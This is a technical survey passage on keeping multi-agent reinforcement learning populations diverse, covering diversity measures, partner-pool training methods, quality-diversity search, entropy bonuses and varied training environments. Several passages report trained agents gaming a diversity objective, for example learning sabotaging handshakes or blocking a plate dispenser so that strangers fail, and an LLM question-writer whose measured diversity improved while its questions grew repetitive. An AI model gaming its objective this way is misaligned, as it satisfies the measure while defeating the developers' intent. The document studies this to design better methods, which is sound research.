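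For two policies with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The score is 2 if the policies have nothing in common, 1.75 if $s = 0.5$, and 1.22 if $s = 0.9$. The score rises in proportion to the number of distinct, equally common types, whereas average pairwise difference levels off. In a large population, two such types give an average difference of 0.5, four give 0.75, and eight give 0.875.

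A population split evenly between two strategies with a similarity of 0.9 has a Vendi Score of 1.22. This makes it slightly more diverse by that measure than the population with one common and three rare strategies, which scores 1.18 if the four have nothing in common. Yet a shock that defeats one of two near-copies will often defeat the other too, so the four-strategy population may have the better chance of containing a strategy that still works.

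### How the measures disagree

The Vendi Score also depends on how the researcher defines similarity. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who take different routes through the kitchen but both only carry onions. The score is 2 if similarity means taking the same route, and 1 if it means doing the same job. The second score is more useful for training a helper, because both cooks need a partner who plates and serves the soup.

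The table compares the cooks with two other pairs of policies. In the second pair, each policy pulls one of two levers at a single step, and a team scores only if both partners pull the same one. The policies in the third pair differ only at a step that doesn't affect the score. All the policies are deterministic.

| Pair of policies | Average difference in actions | Divergence between whole trajectories | Scores with the same partners |
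|---|---|---|---|
| Different routes, same job | High | Maximum | Equal |
| One decisive step in 400 differs | 0.0025 | Maximum | Opposite |
| One harmless step in 400 differs | 0.0025 | Maximum | Equal |

Only the scores distinguish the second pair from the third. A developer who compared actions to remove near-duplicates might delete one of the two lever conventions, and a helper trained with the remaining policies would fail with half of its future partners.

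Scores can mislead too, especially when training optimises them. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, treat two conventions as different if a player following one scores badly with a player following the other. When they trained policies to make this cross-play score low, some learned what the researchers call handshakes. For example, a cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. If its partner picks the plate up, they make soup as usual, and if not, the cook sabotages the game. Players from two pairs that make soup the same way can then score badly together, so the measure counts their strategies as different.

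A measure can also reward useless variety. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) avoids this by counting only distinct ways of succeeding and dividing by the number of attempts. If six of ten attempts succeed, in two different ways, the score is 0.2. This excludes useless behaviour, but it also excludes strategies that fail now and would succeed under other rules.

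### The diversity illusion

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe how a diversity measure can improve while the variety that matters declines. They studied self-play in which one language model, the Challenger, writes maths questions and another, the Solver, learns from them. In R-Zero, an existing method, the Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's most common answer to a question makes up half of its attempts, and is reduced when the question's wording overlaps with others in the same batch.

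The penalty fell during training, but the questions became more repetitive. Li and colleagues call this the *diversity illusion* and distinguish two forms. In the local form, each batch is varied but repeats material from earlier rounds, which the penalty does not count. In the surface form, the questions are worded differently but test the same skill. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs between them, and another how many motorcycles and cars make up 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. The two questions share few words, but both require solving the equations $x+y=10$ and $2x+4y=28$.

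To measure repetition across rounds, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share of new questions marked as equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. With a 4-billion-parameter Solver, the average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five.

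The paper's own method keeps a record of past questions and penalises new questions that resemble them. It also translates each question into a short program with generic variable names and compares the programs instead of the wording. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the maths score reached 52.6 after five rounds. Without the penalty for repeating past questions, the score was 49.6, and without the comparison of programs, it was 50.5.

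Some of the paper's other repetition figures use the same program comparison that the new method trains against, so they would be expected to improve partly for that reason. GPT-4o, a more independent check, still classed more than half of the new questions as repeats. The method also mixes old questions into the Solver's training, and removing them lowered the score by 1.4 points, so greater variety may not explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues add that translating tasks into code may not work in fields that are hard to formalise.

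### Choosing a measure

For coverage of possible partners, the most direct measure is the one that Sarkar and colleagues use to define their goal. For a set of policies $D$ and a set of test partners, it takes the best score that any member of $D$ achieves with each partner, and averages over the partners:

$$S(D)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\in D_{\text{test}}}\Big[\max_{\pi^*\in D} J(\pi^*,\pi)\Big]$$

In the rendezvous task, suppose test partners are spread evenly over the four landmarks and each meeting scores 1. A set of policies that covers all four landmarks then averages 1, and the set in which every policy went west averages 0.25. The formula assumes that someone picks the right policy from the set for each partner. Its usefulness also depends on the quality of the test partners, and human partners are expensive to recruit.

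$S(D)$ also ignores how common each policy is. If 97 of 100 policies go to one landmark and one goes to each of the others, coverage is complete, but a helper that trains with randomly chosen members meets each rare convention in only 1% of episodes. The effective number, 1.18, better reflects this imbalance, so it is more useful for a set of training partners, while a simple count is enough for a stored collection.

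Measures of variety within a pool are not enough to judge how well it resists exploitation, as the dynamite example showed. Liu and colleagues propose *population effectivity*, the best score that some mixture of the members can guarantee against any opponent. The pool of the cautious policy, rock, paper and scissors has an effectivity of −0.2, which it can guarantee by always playing the cautious policy, even though its equilibrium mixture loses by 1 to dynamite. In a large game, developers can only estimate effectivity, which they do by training exploiters.

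The coverage formula can also measure capacity to recover if a range of changed conditions replaces the test partners. In Farmworld, it would have shown that policies that differed in their direction of travel could get around a wall but coped poorly with poisonous chickens. It can't account for changes nobody thought to test. For those, a count of distinct strategies, including rare ones, is a better guide than an effective number, though still a rough one.

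Measuring differences in actions can also reveal diversity that doesn't affect current performance but may be useful later. In the experiment with two gaps, the teams had similar success rates while both gaps were wide, but System Neural Diversity showed that the separate policies still differed. A useless difference would have produced a similar score, so the researchers had to narrow the gap again to find out whether this one was useful.

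## Training methods that keep a population varied

The methods below try to make a population more varied by rewarding differences, storing them or asking for them explicitly. A diversity measure doesn't do this by itself, though it can reveal that a population has become uniform.

### A pool of partners and one policy for all of them

Most methods for cooperating with strangers have two stages. A developer first builds a pool of $K$ partner policies, then freezes them and trains a new policy, the *cooperator*, to maximise its average return with them:

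$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

The training step resembles PSRO's, but the pool doesn't grow in response to the new policy. The cooperator also needs a way to tell its partners apart. In the rendezvous task, it can see which landmark its partner is heading for and follow. In the meeting-point game, it sees nothing before it chooses, so it can only go to the point most common in the pool.

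The methods differ mainly in how they build the pool of training partners. *Fictitious Co-Play* uses policies from several self-play runs, including copies saved earlier in training (checkpoints), so that the cooperator also practises with less skilled partners. Teiletche and colleagues tested a version with three checkpoints from each of four runs, which gave a pool of 12. They point out that the checkpoints tend to behave like the finished policies and differ only in skill, so the 12 partners may follow no more conventions than the original four.

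*Maximum Entropy Population-based Training*, or MEP, trains the partners together and adds a bonus for the entropy of their average policy $\bar\pi$. This entropy has two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{H}(\pi_k) + \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$$

The first part measures how random each partner is, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the partners disagree. Suppose one cook always turns left at a junction and another always turns right. Their average policy is half left and half right, with an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Two cooks who both toss a coin get the same bonus, although their policies are identical.

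MEP also changes the second stage, giving the cooperator more practice with partners it does badly with. It ranks the partners by difficulty and, in the setting Teiletche and colleagues used, selects each in proportion to its rank. With four partners, the easiest gets 10% of the episodes and the hardest 40%.

CoMeDi, the method that Sarkar and colleagues developed, adds partners one at a time. Each new partner $\pi$ maximises

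$$J(\pi,\pi) - 0.25\, J(\pi,\pi_j) + J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi,\pi_j)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the existing partner that $\pi$ scores best with. The middle term rewards incompatibility, and on its own it led to the sabotaging handshakes described earlier. The last term is meant to prevent this. In mixed play, $\pi$ starts an episode with $\pi_j$, and at a random moment a copy of $\pi$ takes over from $\pi_j$. Only the rewards after the switch count, so a cook who has wrecked the kitchen by then loses points too.

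### Partners that fail on purpose

Mixed play doesn't always work. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) show why with a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The pairs (A, C) and (B, E) each score 1, and score 0 when they exchange partners. If training maximises the sum of the two pairs' own scores minus a quarter of the scores after the exchange, these pairs get a total of 2. Replacing C with D lowers the first pair's own score to 0.9, but it also lowers the score with a stranger who plays B from 0 to −1, so the total rises to 2.15. Training therefore favours D, even though C earns more than D whatever the other player does. Mixed play can't prevent this because the game ends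 after one move.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. C is the best response to A, and E is the best response to B, but D is never a best response, so the requirement excludes it.

*Rational Policy Gradient* tries to make policies diverse without teaching them to sabotage others. It gives each policy a training partner, called a manipulator. The policy trains almost entirely to score well with its manipulator, so training doesn't reward it for sabotaging others. The manipulator is trained to increase diversity, but it can do so only by playing in ways that make a different response worth learning. It finds these ways by calculating how its behaviour would alter the policy's next learning steps. The developer discards the manipulators after training.

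The difference was large in Cramped Room, one of the Overcooked kitchens. CoMeDi's policies scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with each other. The low score came from agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that a stranger couldn't finish a dish, not from incompatible ways to cook. Policies from Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both cases, so they had found no real incompatibility, probably because this kitchen has hardly any. Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play policies also did almost as well there with strangers as with their own partners.

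Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether the method's policies can work with others. In Forced Coordination, they did nearly perfectly with partners from every method in the test. Self-play runs with a large entropy bonus often cooperated with one another but were completely incompatible with self-play runs that had a smaller bonus. Raising the bonus, as Forkel and colleagues propose, can therefore help separate runs cooperate with one another without preparing them for partners trained differently.

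Training for diversity gave little protection against partners chosen to expose a policy's weaknesses. In a coin-collecting game where agents couldn't see each other, Lauffer and colleagues searched for partners that some other policy could work with but the tested policy could not. With such a partner, a self-play policy's score fell from 0.98 to 0.16, and the score of a policy from the diversity version of Rational Policy Gradient fell from 0.98 to 0.25. The score of a policy trained against this kind of search fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. The diverse populations had just two members, so larger ones might have done better.

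Rewarding incompatibility also roughly doubled training time in these experiments, and adding the manipulators tripled that. There is no proof that training ends with policies that satisfy the requirement.

### PopGen: strategies in words and code

PopGen starts from descriptions of strategies instead of a numerical reward for difference. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads a description of the environment and proposes many more behaviours than the pool needs, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. It picks the best of them, writes each as a short Python program, and checks recordings of the program against the description. If they don't match, Gemini 3 Pro suggests corrections and Gemini 3 Flash tries again.

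Teiletche and colleagues trained cooperators with four PopGen partners and compared them with cooperators from the other methods. They tested the cooperators with four programs per environment, which they had specified without language models and kept out of training. The environments were the rendezvous task, Overcooked, a foraging game in which some food takes two agents to lift, and a hunting game in which one agent can catch a rabbit but a stag takes two. The table gives each cooperator's reward with the test partner it did worst with, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs.

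| Method | Rendezvous | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| MEP | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Self-play pool | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

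PopGen has the highest mean in every column, but its lead is clear only in the hunting game. In the rendezvous task, it is level with CoMeDi and less consistent. In foraging, its lead over Fictitious Co-Play is small compared with the variation between runs. In Overcooked, a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs gives a standard error of about 20, as large as its lead over CoMeDi. Some of those five cooperators probably scored close to zero with their worst partner.

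PopGen also had the highest average reward over all four test partners in every environment. In Overcooked it averaged 121 and CoMeDi averaged 86, but this lead came from one partner, which fills the pot and starts it but never serves. PopGen's cooperators scored 341 with that partner, while CoMeDi's scored 81. With the other three partners, CoMeDi averaged 88 and PopGen 47. CoMeDi's cooperators mostly loaded the pot, which made them useful to the two partners that only plate and serve.

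The number of different programs in the pool mattered up to a point. Teiletche and colleagues filled eight places in the Overcooked pool with copies of one to eight different programs. With one or two programs, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average worst-case reward rose to as much as 39. The measured diversity of the descriptions stopped growing after four programs, perhaps because the kitchen has only a few distinct jobs.

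Part of PopGen's advantage may come from training with programs, which resemble the test partners, whereas the other methods train with neural networks. When Teiletche and colleagues kept the same descriptions but had the language model write reward functions to train partner networks, the resulting cooperators did worse in all four environments. They attribute this to the programs following their descriptions more accurately, in 66% of judged episodes compared with 43% for the networks. The resemblance between training and test programs could also have contributed. The researchers didn't test PopGen with people, who may behave like neither programs nor networks.

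A cooperator must also be able to use the variety in its pool. Ni and colleagues, who divided the work among specialists, varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, the hardest of their kitchens. Larger pools improved both a single cooperator and the specialists, but the specialists gained more. They grouped partners by similarity, which they measured by having two pairs exchange partners and dividing the scores after the exchange by the scores before. If two pairs each score 200 before the exchange and 50 after, their similarity is 0.25, so they would probably be assigned to different specialists. Self-sabotage would distort this measure too.

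### Quality-diversity search

*Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of good solutions that behave differently. Its best-known algorithm, *MAP-Elites*, divides the possible behaviours into cells and stores the best solution found so far in each cell. At each step it varies stored solutions to make a new one and tests the result. It stores the new solution if the cell for that behaviour is empty or holds a worse solution.

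For driving policies, a developer might divide average speed and distance from the kerb into ten intervals each, giving a grid of 100 cells. A slow policy that scores 0.6 then keeps its place even if fast policies score 0.9, because it competes only with policies in its own cell. Under tournament selection, the fast policies could replace it within a few generations.

The developer has to choose the dimensions in advance. If all 100 policies brake in the same way, the full grid gives little protection against ice. Adding dimensions quickly becomes impractical, since five dimensions with ten intervals each make 100,000 cells.

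In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how a collection of varied behaviours can help a robot adapt to damage. Their robot stored a map of different behaviours and how well each one performed. After it was damaged, it took less than two minutes to find, by trial and error, a behaviour that compensated. It did this without diagnosing the damage or having a plan prepared for it, both of which earlier robots typically needed.

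Competitive games make the grid harder to use because a policy's behaviour and score both depend on its opponent. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that evolves the two sides in turn. In one of its games, a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile mouse. The algorithm evolves cats against a fixed set of mice, keeping a separate collection of cats for each mouse. It then picks some of these cats and evolves mice against them.

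The original version of the algorithm grouped cats by how their chases looked and selected the highest-scoring cat from each group. A cat could therefore be selected because it had faced an easy mouse. Anne and colleagues instead had every stored cat play all the current mice, and ranked the mice by how well each cat did against them. They then grouped cats with similar rankings and selected the strongest from each group.

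The best cat from this method beat 57% of the test mice in a typical run, compared with 42% for the original method and 40% for picking cats at random. Every test mouse lost to at least one cat in the new set, while at least one mouse escaped all the cats from the original method.

The gains in quality were more consistent than the gains in diversity. On a measure of how many kinds of challenge a set presents, the new method did better than the original for cats but worse for the left-hand player in Pong, where it also did worse than random picking. No method produced a Pong player that could score against every opponent. The extra games also require more compute, and the algorithm uses most of them only for selection.

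### The entropy bonus as protection against the worst case

With an entropy bonus, the objective for a single policy becomes

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Researchers had long suspected that this makes policies more robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved it for certain disturbances.

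For changes in the rewards, they showed that maximising this objective is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return over a particular set of altered rewards. In their simplest example, two actions earn 2 and 1, and an adversary may cut these rewards by $d_1$ and $d_2$ (a negative cut is a rise), provided that $e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}\le 2$. The adversary can make a small cut to one reward, but usually has to raise the other.

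A policy that always takes the first action earns 2, and the adversary can reduce this to about 1.31. With an entropy bonus of $\alpha = 1$, the trained policy takes the first action 73% of the time. It earns 1.73 under the original rewards, and the adversary can't reduce this below 1.62. The entropy bonus therefore lowers the reward by 0.27 in the training conditions and raises it by 0.31 in the worst case.

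For changes in the rules, Eysenbach and Levine proved only a lower bound. Let $r$ be the reward the developer cares about, which must be positive, and let $\tilde p$ and $\tilde r$ be the altered rules and rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is

$$\min_{\tilde p,\,\tilde r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; T\exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\, p,\, \bar r)\big)$$

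$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]$$

The guarantee therefore requires training on a more pessimistic reward, $\bar r$. The logarithm in $\bar r$ heavily penalises very low rewards, and the second term favours states where the next state is already hard to predict. Computing the second term requires knowing the rules, unless the next state is equally hard to predict from every state. Training on the ordinary reward with an entropy bonus doesn't give this guarantee for the ordinary reward.

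Eysenbach and Levine's proof covers a wider range of rule changes when the policy has higher entropy, so a small entropy bonus gives little protection. They also tested policies trained with different bonuses on a robot task, moving a puck partway through an episode. All the policies did well without this disturbance, but only the one trained with the largest bonus coped when they moved the puck further.

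In another test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. The standard policy and the policy trained with the bonus both succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus succeeded, and both failed beyond that. The standard policy always took the same route to the hole, while the policy trained with the bonus used many.

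Adding the same amount of noise everywhere does not adequately replace the bonus. In a navigation task with penalised areas near the start, the policy with the bonus acted predictably until it had passed them and then varied its route. This helped it get round a new obstacle later on. A standard policy with added noise could also get round the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalised areas.

### Several solutions to one task

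A policy that varies its route at random may avoid a new obstacle in one episode and hit it in the next. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained an agent to keep its solutions separate so that it could test them and stick with one that worked. Their method, SMERL, gives the policy a label $z$ at the start of each episode, for example a number from 1 to 5. A second network, $q$, tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The reward becomes

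$$r(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of the label, $R(\pi_z)$ is the policy's return with that label and $R^*$ is the best return from ordinary training. With five equally likely labels, the final bracket is 0 if the second network gives every label the same probability and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if it gives the right label probability 1. The factor $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the return is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$ and 0 otherwise, so a policy is rewarded for being different only when its return is close to the best.

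The value of $\varepsilon$ determines which safety margins training can preserve. In the earlier example, the short route past the trap earned 6 and the long one 4, so a policy that takes the long route gets a diversity bonus with $\varepsilon = 2$ but not with $\varepsilon = 1$. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee is limited in the same way. It covers a change only if the policy that is best afterwards was within $\varepsilon$ of the best before and follows the same path in both environments.

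They trained simulated walking robots with five labels in unchanged conditions, then added obstacles, pushed a joint or switched off some motors. After each change, the agent tried each label for one episode and kept the best. The table shows the returns of one robot's five policies under increasingly strong pushes. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
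|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 3 scored worst in training but best at a force of 500. A developer who kept only policy 5, the top scorer in training, would have discarded policy 3. At a force of 900, all five policies did badly, so it hardly mattered which one was kept.

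Across three robots and three kinds of change, SMERL was at least as robust as standard training with an entropy bonus. Some of the gain comes from having five attempts, since standard training with five labels but no reward for difference also beat a single policy in eight of the nine combinations of robot and change. SMERL generally did better than both. Each result is an average over only three runs. Like Derek and Isola's search, the method demonstrates fast adaptation, not zero-shot robustness.

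### When variety pays

More varied training partners don't always produce better policies. McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games. Larger populations were more diverse in all four, but they performed better in only two, including Overcooked, where their agents earned more reward. Population size made no significant difference to performance in the other two, an apple-harvesting game and a game where eight players had to reach their destinations without colliding.

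The gain was clearest in a gridworld version of capture the flag, where the team also trained populations of 16.

| Population size | Elo rating | Expected score against the next smaller population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 751 | |
| 2 | 936 | 74% |
| 4 | 1,042 | 65% |
| 8 | 1,123 | 61% |
| 16 | 1,145 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the ratings with the standard Elo formula. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra agents, and doubling the population from 8 to 16 added little. The ratings come from matches between these populations, so they don't measure how well the agents would do against an opponent trained to exploit them.

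McKee and colleagues studied variety among training partners. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) examines variety within a team. It derives conditions under which teammates who behave differently can earn more than teammates who all behave alike, using a simple model where each agent divides its effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward.

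The answer depends on the curvature of these functions. A function is *Schur-convex* if making its inputs more unequal, without changing their total, never lowers its value, and *Schur-concave* if this never raises its value. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and a plain sum is both.

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort for two tasks, and the team's reward is the sum of the task scores. If each task's score is the larger of the two efforts on it, two identical agents earn at most 1, however they divide their effort. Two specialists earn 2, because each task gets one agent's full effort. If the score is the smaller of the two efforts, as when both agents must lift an object together, identical agents still earn 1 but specialists earn 0. If the score is the sum of the two efforts, both pairs earn 2.

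Amir and colleagues show that a softmax function for combining inputs switches from Schur-concave to Schur-convex as its temperature parameter rises. A developer can therefore adjust the reward to make it more or less valuable for agents to behave differently from one another, without adding a separate bonus for diversity.

Their basic model leaves out space and time, and they extend it to longer tasks by applying the same reward at each step. The model also compares teams under a given reward function, so a gain of zero doesn't mean that differences between agents will remain useless after conditions change, as Bettini and colleagues' experiment with two gaps showed.

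## Varying the environment during training

The methods so far vary the policies in a population. A developer can also vary the conditions the policies train in, from the layout of a level to the rules of the game. This gives a policy practice in more situations, and in some games it helps the policy work with partners it has not trained with.

### Average, worst case and regret

Let $\Theta$ be the set of environments, or *levels*, that training can use, and let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. *Domain randomisation* draws levels at random from a fixed distribution $p$ and maximises the average return:

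$$\max_\pi \sum_{\theta\in\Theta} p(\theta)\,V(\pi;\theta)$$

In the version that *TRACED* (2025) describes, every setting of the environment is equally likely. The levels often come from *procedural generation*, in which a program builds as many as training needs. *Robust optimisation* maximises the return in the worst level instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\theta\in\Theta} V(\pi;\theta)$$

The third objective minimises the largest *regret*, which is the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best return that any policy could get there:

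$$\min_\pi\; \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

The two routes past the trap show how these objectives differ. The long route always earns 4. The short route earns 6 when there is no slipping, 3.72 at a slip rate of 5% and 1.66 at 10%. Suppose the agent must commit to one route without knowing the slip rate, and 90% of episodes have no slipping.

| Objective | Short route, rates 0% and 5% | Long route, rates 0% and 5% | Short route, rates 0% and 10% | Long route, rates 0% and 10% |
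|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5.77 | 4 | 5.57 | 4 |
| Worst return | 3.72 | 4 | 1.66 | 4 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.28 | 2 | 2.34 | 2 |

Maximising the average score selects the short route in both cases, because slippery episodes are rare. Maximising the worst-case score selects the long route in both, even when that means losing 2 points in normal episodes to gain 0.28 in slippery ones. Minimising the maximum regret selects the short route when its loss in slippery episodes is small and the long route when that loss is large. But this criterion also doesn't account for how common each level is. With rates of 0% and 10%, it selects the long route, which scores 2 points less in nine episodes out of ten and 2.34 more in the tenth.

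Worst-case training also gives no reason to prefer either route if the set includes one hopeless level, where the agent falls into the trap whatever it does, because both routes then have a worst return of −10. Regret in that level is zero for both routes, so the level doesn't affect a choice based on regret.

All three formulas cover only the conditions in $\Theta$. At a slip rate of 20% the short route earns −1.81, but if the slip rates in $\Theta$ stop at 5%, the average and regret objectives still select it. The worst-case objective happens to select the long route, which is the right choice here but would be the wrong one if the unforeseen change were a wall across that route.

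### Rare levels and the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares the average and regret objectives on policies that can learn the wrong goal. In one of its games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. Following the opponent's paddle was a similar shortcut in Pong.

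Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 less than a perfect one, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average return may well produce it. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after training, this mouse can fail in that entire 90%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training on average return permits this whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one is no larger than the remaining training error. They also proved that a policy within 0.01 of the regret optimum gets within 0.01 of the best return under any mixture of levels in the set, provided that it can see the whole level.

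In practice, a separate "teacher" program searches for levels with high regret while the policy trains on them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, domain randomisation needed about 10% of training levels to be revealing before the mouse learned to look for the cheese. Methods that stored and replayed high-regret levels needed 1% or less. The most flexible of these, ACCEL, also makes small edits to its stored levels. With access to the exact regret, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

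Exact regret is seldom available, because calculating it requires the best possible return in each level. A common substitute for that return is the highest the agent has achieved there so far. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in the revealing levels, so this estimate understated how much it could improve there, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that in gridworlds, teachers trained on two common regret estimates usually did worse than domain randomisation and never better. Some newer methods avoid the problem by choosing levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

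If the original set contains no revealing levels, a method that only replays levels cannot find any. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits were able to move the cheese out of the corner, because those edits in effect enlarged the set. Someone had to allow that kind of edit beforehand.

### Cross-Environment Cooperation

These objectives deal with changes in the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* whether training in varied environments could also prepare a policy for new partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, is ordinary self-play with a new layout in every episode.

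They first tested it in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, each equally far from both agents. The agents lose a point every step and earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares. An ideal agent loses 3 points in the three steps it takes to reach its square, then gains a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191 out of a nominal 200, or 0.955.

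Policies trained by self-play on a single layout settled on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and failed with new partners. Fictitious Co-Play policies did better on the layout they had practised, because they can learn to go up when the partner goes down, but they failed when the squares and starting positions moved.

Policies trained by self-play on random layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on the standard layout, which they had never seen in training. They scored 0.966 on 100 other new layouts, some of which were presumably easier. Training took no more compute than ordinary self-play. The random layouts probably work somewhat like the random renaming of colours in Other-Play, since a convention like "red goes up" rarely helps when the squares could be anywhere. Policies without memory never reached a positive score.

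Training on varied layouts worked less well when the game allowed more conventions. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that a pair could succeed on either colour. On the standard layout, agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.404 with new partners, compared with 0.251 for agents trained with varied partners and 0.083 for agents trained by ordinary self-play. Even the agents trained on varied layouts missed most of the possible reward.

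For Overcooked, the team wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, plates and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. The generator can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens and ensures that the pair can cook and deliver soup in each one. The team excluded the five standard arrangements from training. They trained agents for 3 billion steps with every method, but the comparison methods used only one kitchen at a time.

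Policies trained on varied layouts did better on average with new partners in the standard kitchens than policies trained in those kitchens. The single-kitchen methods with varied or noisy partners scored zero in 100 new generated kitchens. The training kitchens used the same five sets of walls, so these tests cover new arrangements of objects but not new wall layouts. Further training in one standard kitchen improved scores there but reduced them in the generated kitchens.

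Eighty people then played, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The policies trained on varied layouts had not trained in either kitchen, but they scored higher with human partners than Fictitious Co-Play did. They scored lower than E3T, which trains in the test kitchen with a partly random partner and learns to predict what the partner will do. People still preferred the policies trained on varied layouts on all seven survey questions, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of a partner's way is a general habit that helps in many kitchens, even when it means earning less reward.

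### Varying partners and layouts together

Jha and colleagues also tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's noisy partners to training on random layouts. The average score in the standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found a combination that worked, called Cross-Environment Co-Play. It builds its pool of partners as Fictitious Co-Play does, but both the partners and the cooperator train on random layouts. If $S(\pi,\pi';m)$ is the score of two policies in layout $m$, the training objectives are

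$$\begin{aligned}
\text{varied partners:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{i}\,[S(\pi,\pi_i;m_0)]\\
\text{varied layouts:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{m}\,[S(\pi,\pi;m)]\\
\text{both:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{m,i}\,[S(\pi,\pi_i;m)]
\end{aligned}$$

where $\pi_i$ is a partner from the pool and $m_0$ is the single training layout.

The clearest test was the foraging task described earlier, in which two agents must reach one of two goals and stay there together. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, policies trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as the combined method. The task resembles the meeting-point game with $K=2$, except that the goals move between episodes. Two unrelated conventions would agree half the time in that game, which is similar to the ratio between the scores, but this may be a coincidence because agents in the foraging task can change course during an episode.

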